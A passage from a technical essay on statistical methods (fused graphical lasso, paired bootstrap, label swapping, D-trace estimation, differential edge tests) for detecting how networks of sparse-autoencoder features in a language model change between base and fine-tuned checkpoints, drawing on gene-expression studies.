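The fit was therefore fast because its penalties removed almost every edge. At the same settings, the chain of three features would have no edges. Of the remaining edges, 45 per cent joined different measurements of the same gene, which are like near-duplicate SAE features. The two networks shared 134 edges, while 202 appeared only in the cancer network and 18 only in the control network. Many of the genes in the largest cancer-only group help build ribosomes, so the result makes biological sense. But the edge counts are a poor measure of how much the networks differ. At this threshold, two genes with no other strong correlations would get a cancer-only edge if their correlation were 0.96 in patients and 0.94 in controls.

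A reviewer pointed out that the rule helps only when the penalties are large. Danaher and colleagues replied that they usually will be, since people can interpret only very sparse networks and most datasets have far fewer samples than variables. The second reason doesn't apply to a few hundred features measured on many thousands of tokens. With λ₁ at 0.01, a pair of features gets a link whenever its average correlation exceeds 0.01, so most features would probably end up in one block.

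The screening rule is hardly needed at that size anyway. In *A Semismooth Newton-Based Proximal Augmented Lagrangian Method for Joint Estimation*, Wang, Liu and Liu (2026) timed ADMM without screening at 7 to 12 seconds for five networks of 500 nodes and 30 to 40 seconds for five networks of 1,000. They also give an exact version of the rule for any number of networks, which would help someone comparing a series of checkpoints, but they too report that small penalties may reveal only a single block. The rule also requires the blocks to be the same in every network. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Exact Hybrid Covariance Thresholding for Joint Graphical Lasso* that a small difference between two networks can merge blocks that are separate in each. They offer a rule for the group penalty that lets the blocks differ.

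### How well it finds changed edges in simulations

Danaher and colleagues simulated three networks of 500 nodes with 150 samples each. The first had 490 edges in ten separate subnetworks. The second lacked one of these subnetworks, and the third lacked that one and another, so the three pairwise comparisons contain 196 real differences in total. Over 100 simulated datasets, with penalties chosen by the AIC (described below), the fused version found an average of 77 real differences and reported 4,977 false ones, so about 1.5 per cent of the differences it reported were real. The group version found 53 and reported 1,456 false ones.

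They then compared two 500-node networks using fixed penalties. One network had ten subnetworks, and the other lacked two of them. The fused version used λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1.

| Penalty | Samples per network | Real edges found | Reported edges that were false | Real changes found | Reported changes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused | 50 | 50% | 97% | 26% | 99.6% |
| Fused | 200 | 57% | 5% | 23% | 49% |
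| Fused | 500 | 59% | 0.1% | 19% | 4% |
| Group | 500 | 52% | 1% | 19% | 92% |

At 200 samples, the edges of each network were reliable, but half of the reported changes were false. At 500 samples, the fused version's reported changes were reliable too, but it missed four out of five real changes and found fewer than it had at 200 samples. This is probably because noise in the smaller sample pushed the estimates of some modest differences past the fixed penalty, and with more data those estimates fell below it. The group version found as many real changes at 500 samples, but it reported many more false ones.

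Every real change in these simulations was an edge that disappeared. Fine-tuning seems more likely to strengthen or weaken existing links, and more recent simulations suggest that such changes are much harder to detect. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection* compared ten methods, including both versions of the joint graphical lasso, on networks of 100 nodes. It scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of pairs and close to 0 for random guessing when few pairs have changed. Estimating two networks together raised the score for recovering each one by about 0.15 to 0.20 over estimating them separately, but scores for finding edges that had appeared or disappeared rarely exceeded 0.5. When only the strengths of a hub's edges changed, every method scored below 0.10 in two of the three types of network, with either 50 or 200 samples. A language model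 can provide far more samples, so these scores suggest that the task is difficult but don't predict how well the methods would work on activations.

### Tuning for differences instead of prediction

Danaher and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂ and keeping the pair with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC),

Σ_k [n_k tr(SᵏΩᵏ) − n_k log det Ωᵏ + 2E_k],

where E_k is the number of non-zero entries in Ωᵏ. When a full grid would take too long, they suggest a fine search over λ₁ followed by a quick one over λ₂. The AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, and in their simulations it did tend to choose models close to the true distribution. These were also the models with 4,977 false differences.

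One reason is that the penalty that predicts best is small enough to let in noise, here in the form of tiny false differences. Cross-validation is a poor guide for a single network for the same reason. The AIC makes the problem of false differences worse by counting two equal non-zero entries as two parameters, exactly as if they were different, so a difference in value adds nothing to the count. Counting tied entries once would be a sensible correction.

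Lingjærde and Richardson (2023), in *StabJGL*, show that the AIC can select far too many edges. They simulated three identical networks of 100 nodes with 150, 200 and 300 samples. The AIC selected λ₂ = 0.021, and only 22 to 46 per cent of the edges in the fused fits were in the true networks. On protein data from three cancers, it kept more than two thirds of all possible edges. The extended BIC, with γ at 0.2, selected too few edges, giving an empty graph in half of the simulated settings.

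Their alternative is to hold λ₂ at a small value, fit the networks to many random subsamples, and take the smallest λ₁ at which the fits agree well enough about which edges exist. They then choose λ₂ by the ordinary BIC. For the identical networks, this gave λ₂ = 0.067. About 90 per cent of the reported edges were real, but the share of real edges found fell from about 90 to 66 per cent.

The default for "well enough" is too lenient for a differential network, because it allows two subsample fits to differ on an average of 10 per cent of all pairs, or 4,485 pairs for 300 features. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection* also tested a 5 per cent limit, applied to both penalties of its own method. It compared each criterion with the best setting on the grid, using a score that combines the share of real changes found with the share of reported changes that are real. For edges that appeared or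 disappeared, the median shortfall from the best score was 93 per cent with the AIC, 63 per cent with the 10 per cent limit, 34 per cent with the extended BIC and 27 per cent with the 5 per cent limit. The ranking may not carry over exactly to the fused graphical lasso, but the AIC also failed in the other simulations.

For activations, the analyst can set λ₂ more directly by running two separate sets of similar prompts through the base checkpoint and fitting them as if they came from different checkpoints. Any difference found is then false, so the analyst can raise λ₂ until few remain. Reporting results for several values of λ₂ is also useful, because a change that remains under a large penalty is stronger evidence than one that appears only under a small one.

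### Assumptions that activations violate

Danaher and colleagues assume that all observations are independent, both within and between groups. Their lung cancer data came from different people. Activations violate both parts of this assumption, because neighbouring tokens are related and both checkpoints process the same text. *Joint Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation* (Tsai, Koyejo and Kolar, 2021) describes a similar problem in brain scans, where correlation over time can reduce the effective sample size.

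The method also assumes Gaussian data. SAE features are far from Gaussian, so a difference between two entries may reflect a change in how often a feature is active.

Because the fused penalty compares precision entries, which depend on scale, every feature should be scaled to variance 1 at each checkpoint. Danaher and colleagues also describe a version that works with partial correlations. It divides the penalty on each pair of features by the square root of the product of their diagonal precision entries. This version assumes that each feature's diagonal entry is the same in every network, which is false in the chain, where the entry for B falls although only one link changed.

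The last assumption is that both networks are sparse, though the fused penalty tolerates violations of it better than one might expect. Omitted features can fill a network with weak false edges, as the earlier example of a hidden parent showed. If the parent affects its children equally at both checkpoints, the false edges are the same in both networks and cancel in the comparison. But if fine-tuning changes the parent's influence, the false edges between its children all change together. The fit would then show either a cluster of changed edges or, if each change is small enough, none of the changes.

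## Accounting for shared prompts and related tokens

Shared prompts and related tokens both violate the joint graphical lasso's assumption of independence. Pairing each token's activations at the base and tuned checkpoints makes a comparison more precise than the usual formulas would give, while dependence between tokens from the same prompt makes it less precise.

### What pairing gains

Suppose an analyst estimates the same entry at both checkpoints, each time with variance v, and the two estimates have correlation r. The variance of their difference is 2v(1 − r). A method that assumes independence gives 2v. If r is 0.95, the true variance is 0.1v, which is 20 times smaller, and the standard error is about 4.5 times smaller. An unusual sample of shared prompts pushes both estimates the same way, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error.

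Biomedical researchers also use paired designs to remove differences between individuals, as Roverato and Nguyen (2023) note in *Exploration of the Search Space of Gaussian Graphical Models for Paired Data*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when comparing two language models' scores on the same questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

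The size of r for a network entry depends on the features. *Joint Estimation of Sparse Networks with application to Paired Gene Expression data* (Caballe Mestres, Bochkina and Mayer, 2016) derives an approximation. It uses the residuals from regressing each feature on all the others at the same checkpoint, and the correlation between that feature's residuals at the two checkpoints. For two features without an edge, r is roughly the product of their two residual correlations.

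| Correlation of each feature's remainder across checkpoints | r | Variance of the difference, relative to the independence formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gain therefore shrinks quickly as the checkpoints diverge. In Chopra's safety-trained model, the average cosine between SAE feature vectors before and after training ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across three layers. These values suggest that the lower rows of the table may be more realistic for SAE features than the upper ones, although cosines of whole vectors are not correlations of single features.

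Joint methods built for independent groups still seem usable on paired data, although Ranciati, Roverato and Luati (2020) say in *Fused graphical lasso for brain networks with symmetries* that such methods no longer apply. Each likelihood term in the joint graphical lasso uses only one checkpoint's covariance matrix, and pairing doesn't bias either matrix. But ignoring the pairing makes the estimate of noise wrong, so an analyst who does this will usually set the fused penalty too high and miss real changes.

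Caballe Mestres and colleagues keep the two separate precision matrices and correct the penalty. Their weighted fused graphical lasso scales each difference by its estimated standard error before applying the threshold, so noisy pairs no longer have an advantage. In their written objective, however, the weights multiply the penalty, which would have the opposite effect, so anyone implementing the method should check the direction. In simulations with 200 to 400 nodes and 25 to 500 samples, they compared the weighted and ordinary fused versions at equal network sizes. They scored each version by the number of real changes it found minus the number of false ones it reported, and the weights improved this score by less than a third of an edge on average. The clearer benefit was that pairs with high and low r had similar chances of being reported.

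### A joint network answers a different question

Another approach puts both checkpoints into one network. With 300 features there are 600 nodes, and the joint precision matrix has a block for each checkpoint and blocks for the links between them. *On the application of Gaussian graphical models to paired data problems* (Ranciati and Roverato, 2024) describes the paired-data graphical lasso, which applies the usual sparsity penalty to the whole matrix and adds a fused penalty that pulls the two checkpoint blocks towards each other. The fused penalty also pulls the link between feature A before fine-tuning and feature B after it towards the link between B before and A after. The symmetric graphical lasso, which Ranciati and colleagues developed earlier to compare the brain's hemispheres, fuses only the two within-group blocks.

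The simulations give modest support for these methods. Ranciati and Roverato used networks of 100 nodes, 50 per group, with 100 to 1,500 samples. Compared with the ordinary graphical lasso, their method produced fewer false edges when the two groups were identical and did about equally well when half of the parameters matched. When none matched, it found more true edges but also more false ones.

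The earlier method did worse at telling equal entries from unequal ones, which is the task that matters here. With 70 nodes and 400 samples, only about 28 per cent of the non-zero entries it set equal were truly equal in the sparser networks, and 54 per cent in the denser ones. It also found a smaller share of the true edges than the ordinary graphical lasso did, about 48 per cent compared with 58 per cent in the sparser networks. Ranciati and colleagues chose the penalties using the true networks, so an analyst with real data should expect worse results.

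A more basic problem is what the blocks mean. Let Σ_B and Σ_T be the covariance matrices of the base and tuned checkpoints, and C the matrix of covariances between them. Inverting the joint covariance matrix by blocks gives, for the base checkpoint,

(Σ_B − C Σ_T⁻¹ Cᵀ)⁻¹.

The subtracted term is the part of the base features' covariance that the tuned features predict. The block is therefore the precision matrix of the base features with every tuned feature held fixed, including each feature's own counterpart. It equals the separate precision matrix, Σ_B⁻¹, only if C is zero.

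Suppose features A and B have variance 1 and correlate at 0.6 at the base checkpoint, and each tuned feature equals its base counterpart plus independent noise of variance 0.01. The separate networks reflect that almost nothing has changed, but the joint network doesn't.

| A–B edge | Separate networks, base → tuned | Joint network, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Precision entry | −0.94 → −0.91 | −0.94 → 0 |
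| Partial correlation | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0 |

In the joint network, the tuned features have no edge between them because only independent noise remains once their base counterparts are known. In general, the tuned block describes how the tuned features' deviations from the base checkpoint's predictions relate to one another. An analyst who read the blocks as the two checkpoints' separate networks would wrongly report that fine-tuning had removed the A–B edge.

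*Joint Estimation of Multiple Dependent Gaussian Graphical Models* (2016) presents a related model that can handle more than two groups. It splits each measurement into a part shared by all groups and a part specific to one group, and estimates a separate network for each part. With two checkpoints, each checkpoint's specific network would likewise describe the activity that remains after the shared part is removed.

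Nearly identical activations also make the joint model unstable. In the example, a feature and its counterpart correlate at 0.995, and the precision entry between them is −100. As with other near-duplicates, a tiny change in the correlation can halve this entry. The graphical lasso also shrinks it heavily, from −100 to −4.5 when fitted to only A and its counterpart with a penalty of 0.1. The model then conditions on the counterpart only partially, so the meaning of the other edges depends on the penalty. Features computed before the first layer that fine-tuning changed are identical at both checkpoints, which makes the joint covariance matrix singular.

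Gene data rarely have this problem because two tissues from one patient differ much more than two checkpoints do. Ranciati and Roverato studied 89 genes in tumours and adjacent healthy tissue from 114 breast cancer patients, and their selected network had only seven edges between the tissues. Removing them raised the deviance, a measure of poor fit, by 43.6, compared with a cut-off of 14.1, so they concluded that these links could not be ignored. (They tested edges that they had selected from the same data, which favours keeping them.)

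For checkpoints, it is better to estimate the two networks separately or with the fused penalty, and to use the pairing only to estimate the uncertainty of their difference.

### Tokens from one prompt

A feature for explosives that is active on one token of a prompt is likely to be active on others. The hundredth token of a prompt therefore adds less information than the first token of a new one. The standard formula for clustered data divides the number of tokens by

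1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tokens per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 100,000 tokens carry about as much information as 9,200 independent ones, and standard errors are 3.3 times as large as the token count suggests.

Miller found an effect of similar size on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the score was only as precise as one from about 1,000 independent questions.

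A covariance is an average of products, so ρ must be the within-prompt correlation of the product of the two features' activations. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses this fact in a formula for time series. If two unrelated features each have a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, their product has a within-prompt correlation of only 0.01, and the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 50,000 independent ones. The figure of 9,200 applies when each feature has a within-prompt correlation of about 0.32. The effective sample size therefore differs between pairs of features, and it is smallest for pairs in which both features follow the topic of the prompt.

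Adding prompts helps much more than lengthening them. With ρ at 0.1, 1,000 prompts of any length are equivalent to at most 10,000 independent tokens, while 10,000 prompts of ten tokens each are equivalent to about 53,000. If the analyst studies one position at a time, such as the last token of the request, each prompt supplies one token and the sample size is the number of prompts.

Using the smaller sample size of 9,200 instead of 100,000 throughout the extended BIC (with γ = 0.5) also raises the cut-off for partial correlations among 300 nodes from 0.015 to 0.047.

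One could try to remove the dependence between tokens before fitting, but the results may depend on the method. Ranciati and colleagues removed the time dependence from a healthy person's brain scan in three different ways, fitted the same model each time, and got networks with 282, 373 and 524 edges. Resampling whole prompts avoids having to choose a model of the dependence.

### Resampling whole prompts

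For a single covariance, Miller's formula for paired and clustered scores gives the standard error directly. Centre the activations at each checkpoint, multiply the two features' activations on token t, and subtract the base product from the tuned product to get d_t. The standard error of the average difference d̄ is

(1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{t in c} (d_t − d̄) )² ),

where c runs over the prompts and n is the number of tokens. Adding up the deviations within each prompt before squaring is what accounts for related tokens.

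Precision entries depend on the whole matrix, so the bootstrap is easier. With 1,000 prompts, each bootstrap sample consists of 1,000 prompts drawn with replacement, including every selected token of each drawn prompt and its activations at both checkpoints. Both networks are then re-estimated from the sample, and the difference in each entry is recorded. After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of each difference estimates its standard error. Keeping the checkpoints together preserves the pairing, and keeping the prompts whole preserves the dependence among tokens. Prompts should be drawn separately from the harmful, harmless and ordinary groups so that their proportions stay fixed.

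A penalised fit sets many differences to exactly zero, which can make their spread look too small. If there are many more prompts than nodes, the plain inverse of the covariance matrix is better for estimating the spread. Stability selection also needs to use random halves of the prompts instead of the tokens.

Prompts can be related to each other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changed models' answers to 30 questions on each of two topics, with each question paraphrased six ways. Kaplan resampled whole questions because the answers to paraphrases are correlated. Prompts made from one template should likewise be resampled together.

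### Swapping the checkpoint labels

The bootstrap measures uncertainty, but it doesn't estimate how many edges would appear to change even if nothing had. Kaplan checks this by comparing two samples of answers from the same model. That doesn't work for activations on fixed text, because a second run gives identical values. Running different prompts through the base checkpoint, as suggested earlier for choosing the fused penalty, does produce noise, but at the level of unpaired data, which would be 4.5 times too large at r = 0.95.

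Caballe Mestres and colleagues use a permutation test that preserves the pairing. Adapted to prompts, it works as follows.

1. Centre each feature and scale it to variance 1 at each checkpoint.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the activations of the two checkpoints on all of that prompt's tokens.
3. Refit the networks with the original penalties and record a summary, such as the number of changed edges or the largest change.
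4. Repeat T times. If k of the results are at least as large as the one from the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

The swap must cover the whole prompt because fine-tuning may raise a feature on every token of one prompt and lower it on every token of another. Swapping tokens separately would break up these shared changes and make chance differences look too small.

Centring matters because the swap mixes data from the two checkpoints. Without it, two unrelated features whose activations both rose after fine-tuning would look correlated in every swapped dataset, as happens when different types of prompt are pooled.

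The swap assumes that exchanging the checkpoints would leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. This is a stronger condition than equality of the two precision matrices, which is how Caballe Mestres and colleagues describe the null hypothesis. Ranciati and Roverato show that in the Gaussian case, the two covariance matrices must be equal, and for any features A and B, the covariance of A at the base checkpoint with B at the tuned one must equal that of B at the base checkpoint with A at the tuned one. For non-Gaussian activations, the rest of the joint distribution must also stay the same after the exchange. A small p-value could therefore reflect a change in how often a feature is active instead of a change in any edge.

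For a single covariance, swapping a prompt just reverses the sign of its contribution to the difference, so with many prompts the test is approximately valid even if other things have changed. The same isn't true of a precision entry, because a large change elsewhere in the matrix can affect it. The bootstrap is therefore safer for judging individual edges, while the swap is better suited to judging the network as a whole.

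Using colon tissue from 25 patients, Caballe Mestres and colleagues swapped the healthy and tumour labels 20 times for each group of genes. In one group, 70 edges appeared only in healthy tissue, compared with 0 to 30 after swapping. In the smallest group, the number of differences was within the range that swapping produced, so there was no evidence of a change. Twenty swaps can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a serious test needs several hundred swaps.

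The Network Comparison Test has an option for one group measured twice, which van Borkulo documents in *Statistical Comparison of Two Networks Based on Several Invariance Measures*. But *Comparing network structures on three aspects*, which introduced the test, presents it for two independent datasets. If each row is a token, the paired option would also swap tokens instead of prompts.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false, and a test with enough prompts would reject it even if every change were trivial. The number of changed edges that swapping produces is more useful than the test result, and it is a better guide for setting the fused penalty than a comparison of two separate sets of prompts.

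## Estimating and testing the difference directly

The joint graphical lasso estimates two whole networks to find the few places where they differ. For 300 features, that means estimating 89,700 off-diagonal entries, and the method assumes that most of them are zero at each checkpoint. Activations may not meet this assumption, because omitted features create weak false edges. If these edges are the same at both checkpoints, they cancel in the difference Δ = Ω¹ − Ω². A method that estimates Δ directly needs only Δ to be sparse.

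*A Bayesian approach to differential edges with probabilistic interactions* lists two more advantages of direct estimation. It fits half as many parameters, and it can find edges that exist in both groups but differ in strength. The fused penalty can also find such edges, so the weaker sparsity assumption is probably the main benefit.

However, fine-tuning does not necessarily produce a sparse Δ. If it moves activations along a few directions, Δ may have small non-zero entries almost everywhere. Scaling features to variance 1 can also make a change in one entry appear in others. Suppose fine-tuning changes the B–C precision entry in the chain of three features from −0.94 to −0.33 and leaves every other entry alone, including the diagonal. The three variances then fall from 1 to 0.88, 0.67 and 0.67. Scaling each feature back to variance 1 moves the A–B entry from −0.94 to −0.72, so a second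 edge appears to have changed. The analysis is therefore worth running twice, once with each checkpoint scaled separately and once with each feature's scale kept the same across checkpoints.

### An equation for the difference

Multiply Δ by the base covariance matrix on the left and the tuned one on the right:

Σ¹ΔΣ² = Σ¹Ω¹Σ² − Σ¹Ω²Σ² = Σ² − Σ¹.

The last step works because a covariance matrix times its inverse is the identity. The result links Δ to two covariance matrices, which we can estimate without inverting a matrix.

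We can check it on two features with variance 1 whose correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In each matrix below, the two diagonal entries are equal.

| Matrix | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ω¹ | 1.56 | −0.94 |
| Ω² | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| Δ | 0.46 | −0.61 |
| Σ¹Δ | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| Σ¹ΔΣ² | 0 | −0.30 |
| Σ² − Σ¹ | 0 | −0.30 |

The last two rows agree, as they should. The original chain, where fine-tuning halves the B–C correlation and all variances stay at 1, gives the same numbers. Its Δ has this 2 × 2 block for B and C and zeros in every entry that involves A. The A–C correlation also falls, by 0.18, but according to the equation, that fall comes from the B–C block.

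Tsai and colleagues define Δ as it is defined here but print the right-hand side as Σ¹ − Σ². Implementing the equation as printed would return the tuned network minus the base one, which reverses the sign of Δ.

### Two estimators built on the equation

With sample covariance matrices S¹ and S², the equation holds only approximately, and many matrices may come close to satisfying it. Zhao, Cai and Li (2014) choose the one with the smallest entries. As Tsai and colleagues describe it, their estimator minimises the sum of the absolute entries of Δ, subject to the condition that no entry of

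S¹ΔS² − (S² − S¹)

is larger than λ in absolute value.

Yuan, Xi and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Network Analysis via Lasso Penalized D-Trace Loss*, turn the equation into a function to minimise. For a symmetric Δ, their D-trace loss is

½ tr(S¹ΔS²Δ) − tr(Δ(S² − S¹)),

and they add λ times the sum of the absolute entries of Δ, including the diagonal. For a single variable with variances a and b, the loss is ½abδ² − δ(b − a). Its minimum is at δ = (b − a)/ab, which equals 1/a − 1/b, the difference between the two precisions. The matrix version works the same way. It is convex, and without the penalty its minimum is the difference between the two inverse sample covariance matrices, if both inverses exist.

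The table shows the exact D-trace solutions for the chain with unlimited data.

| λ | Estimated size of the B–C change | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | B–C |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | B–C |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | B–C |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | B–C |
| 0.30 or more | 0 | None |
| True value | 0.61 | B–C |

With two separate graphical lassos at a penalty of 0.1, all three pairs appeared to have changed. The D-trace estimator does not make this error at any penalty, although it heavily shrinks its estimate of the real change.

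Yuan and colleagues prove that the estimator finds the right pairs with high probability if the sample is large enough, the changes are strong enough, and the changed entries don't predict the unchanged ones too well. The last requirement resembles the graphical lasso's incoherence condition, which also requires a sum to stay below 1. For the chain, the estimator's sum is 0.6, whereas the graphical lasso's sums were 1.56 and 1.08. The guarantee for the estimator of Zhao, Cai and Li is stricter. Yuan and colleagues note that, with variances of 1, it allows no correlation above 1/(2s), where s is the number of non-zero entries in Δ. The chain has four such entries, so the limit is 0.125, below the actual correlation of 0.6.

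The D-trace loss is also much faster to minimise. Each iteration takes time proportional to p³, compared with p⁴ for the constrained problem. Tang, Yu and Wang (2019), in *A Fast Iterative Algorithm for High-dimensional Differential Network*, timed both on sparse networks of 100 nodes with 50 values of λ. The constrained estimator took 14 minutes and the original D-trace algorithm took 1.7 seconds. Their new algorithm for the D-trace loss took 0.7 seconds. With 800 nodes, it took 65 seconds and the original D-trace algorithm took 848. Its speed advantage is largest when there are fewer samples than nodes. Activation data usually have more samples than nodes, but either D-trace algorithm can handle a few hundred features.

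Choosing λ is harder. Yuan and colleagues used a version of the BIC, and in one simulation with 100 nodes and 500 samples per group, their estimator found only 15 per cent of the real changes, though 98 per cent of the changes it reported were real. In the same simulation, the fused graphical lasso found 95 per cent of the real changes under one version of the BIC and less than 1 per cent under another. Tuning evidently affected the results more than the choice of estimator did.

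The label swap from the previous section gives a better way to choose λ. The D-trace estimate is empty exactly when λ is at least the largest absolute entry of S¹ − S², so an analyst can choose λ without any fitting. They can swap the checkpoint labels on whole prompts several hundred times, record the largest absolute entry each time, and set λ to the 95th percentile of those values. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the estimated network would then be empty about 95 per cent of the time. With 300 features, an effective sample of 9,200 tokens and a correlation of 0.95 between paired estimates, λ would be about 0.016, which would leave the B–C change almost unshrunk.

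The loss depends on the data only through two covariance matrices, so other estimates of those matrices can replace the usual ones. *Inferring Differential Networks by Integrating Gene Expression Data With Additional Knowledge* uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for data that are not Gaussian. Features that are mostly zero still produce tied ranks, so density-ratio methods may suit them better.

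Whichever covariance estimate is used, Δ shows only how the two networks differ, not what each one looks like. An entry of −0.61 could mean that a strong edge weakened, that a moderate one vanished, or that a new one appeared with the opposite sign. For each reported pair, the analyst should also look up the precision entry at each checkpoint.

### One test per pair

A penalised estimate of Δ comes with no measure of uncertainty, so we need a test to judge how confident we can be that a particular edge changed. Shojaie explains why it doesn't work to compute a confidence interval for the edge at each checkpoint and check which intervals include zero. Suppose an entry is −0.30 at the base checkpoint and −0.15 at the tuned one, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first interval excludes zero, so the edge seems to have disappeared. But for independent samples, the difference of 0.15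 has a standard error of 0.11, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

Xia, Cai and Cai (2015) test the difference itself. Their method, which Plaksienko and colleagues summarise, regresses each node on all the others at each checkpoint and works with what the regressions leave unexplained. If e_i and e_j are these residuals for nodes i and j, then

Ω_ij = cov(e_i, e_j) / (var e_i × var e_j).

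For A and B in the chain at the base checkpoint, this is −0.282 / (0.64 × 0.47) = −0.94, as before. With many nodes and few samples, the regressions need a lasso penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and biases the residual covariances. The method corrects this bias (debiasing), then divides the difference between the two entries by its standard error.

For independent Gaussian samples, the variance of an estimated entry Ω_ij is about (Ω_iiΩ_jj + Ω_ij²)/n. With 100 samples per checkpoint, the B–C change of 0.61 therefore has a standard error of 0.25, which puts it 2.5 standard errors from zero. With 400 samples per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 0.12 and the change is 4.9 standard errors from zero.

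Whether 4.9 standard errors is enough depends on the number of tests. A network of 200 nodes has 19,900 pairs, so testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 995 false changes if nothing had changed. A dictionary of 131,072 features has 8.6 billion pairs and would produce about 430 million. To keep the chance of any false change below 5 per cent, a difference must be 4.7 standard errors from zero with 200 nodes and 6.9 with 131,072. The cut-off rises slowly with the number of pairs, so the greater obstacles to testing a whole dictionary are computation and how rarely features are active together.

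Most analysts will accept a few false edges to find more real ones. They can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/N, where k is its position in the list and N is the number of tests. It reports that pair and all those before it. If it reports 100 of 19,900 pairs, the cut-off is only 3.7 standard errors, and at most about five of the 100 should be false. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but tests for pairs that share a node can depend on each other in more complicated ways.

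Two other methods vary this approach. Liu (2017) tests partial correlations, which are unaffected by changes of scale, but with enough data this test would flag the A–B edge in the chain. ONDSA (Chen, Murabito and Lunetta, 2024) regresses each pair of nodes on all the others and adjusts for the dependence among tests. Plaksienko and colleagues list all three methods as controlling the false discovery rate asymptotically, as the sample grows.

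For activations, the standard error should be computed by resampling whole prompts, as in the previous section, instead of with this formula. If the effective sample size is many times the number of nodes, ordinary regressions work without a penalty, so debiasing is unnecessary. These regressions give the inverse of each covariance matrix, so the test starts from the same estimate as the D-trace loss with λ = 0. The D-trace estimator then applies the same penalty to every entry, while the test compares each entry with its own standard error.

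Zhao and colleagues argued that tests of value mislead when the question is about structure. They proposed differential connectivity analysis (DCA), which tests nodes instead of pairs, so 200 nodes require only 200 tests. For each node, DCA estimates the neighbours at both checkpoints and keeps those common to both. It then tests whether any other node still helps predict that node at either checkpoint after accounting for the common neighbours. In the chain, B is C's only neighbour at both checkpoints, and A adds nothing to the prediction of C once B is known, so DCA would report no change.

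DCA relies on finding all the common neighbours of the node being tested. If it misses one, that neighbour will still help predict the node and will look like a difference. This also explains an odd result in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues. Using the same data to choose the neighbours and run the test should produce too many false positives, but it controlled them better than splitting the data did, because the first step missed more common neighbours when it had only half the data.

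### Six methods on the same data

Plaksienko and colleagues compared the D-trace estimator, the fused graphical lasso and these four tests on networks of 200 nodes. They created the differences in three ways:

- Random: edges swap endpoints, so the changes have no particular pattern.
- Scale-free: a whole group of connected nodes, including some hubs, loses its edges.
- Star: one or two hubs lose all their edges, about 50 for each hub.

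The first network had about 200 or 400 edges, and about 50 or 100 edges differed. With 100 or 400 samples per group, this made 24 settings, and the researchers generated 50 datasets for each. They varied each method's penalty or significance level over a wide range and plotted the share of real changes found against the share of reported changes that were false. The curves therefore show how well each method can separate real changes from noise, not how well it would do with a penalty or significance level chosen from the data.

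The D-trace estimator did best overall. Its lead was usually small, but it clearly beat most of the others when hubs lost their edges in the 200-edge networks. When the share of false edges had to be very low, however, the tests often found more real edges. The tests of precision entries and of partial correlations performed similarly, and DCA matched or slightly beat them. ONDSA did better than the other tests in some settings and worse in others.

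The fused graphical lasso did worst and found nothing in the star setting. This may somewhat understate its performance, because the comparison fixed its sparsity penalty at 0.1 and varied only the fused penalty. But the ranking makes sense, because the method was designed to estimate two similar networks well, not to find where they differ.

Performance varied little with the number of changed edges, but it dropped sharply when the first network had 400 edges instead of 200, or when the sample size fell from 400 to 100. The tests of precision entries and partial correlations generally kept the false discovery rate at the chosen level, except in the star setting. ONDSA also exceeded that level in one random setting. DCA's rate was usually below the chosen level but sometimes far above it, mostly with 100 samples.

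The design limits what we can infer about fine-tuning in two ways. Every real change was an edge that appeared or disappeared at full strength, so the comparison doesn't show how well any method detects a weakened link. Also, when a node lost edges, its diagonal precision entry fell, which changed the partial correlations of its remaining edges. The test of partial correlations could detect these real differences, which would then be counted as errors.

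They then applied all six methods to the activity of 139 genes in 231 patients with one subtype of breast cancer and 95 with another.

| Method | What it compares | Changed edges reported |
|---|---|---|
| Xia, Cai and Cai's test | Precision entries | 18 |
| DCA | Sets of neighbours | 10 |
| Fused graphical lasso | Precision entries | 10 |
| Liu's test | Partial correlations | 8 |
| D-trace estimator | Precision entries | 5 |
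| ONDSA | Precision entries | 4 |

Together, the six methods reported 36 distinct edges out of 9,591 possible ones, and all six agreed on only one, between the genes EGFR and KIT. Five methods found a second edge and four found a third. The counts imply that between 26 and 29 of the edges were each reported by only one method. Some disagreement is natural because the methods define a change differently, but even the four that compare precision entries reported between 4 and 18 edges each.

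Plaksienko and colleagues consider the EGFR–KIT edge real because earlier studies link the activity of both genes to one of the subtypes. Those studies support a change in each gene's activity more than a change in the relation between the two genes. The agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be, because an unusual sample of patients would mislead all six methods in the same way.

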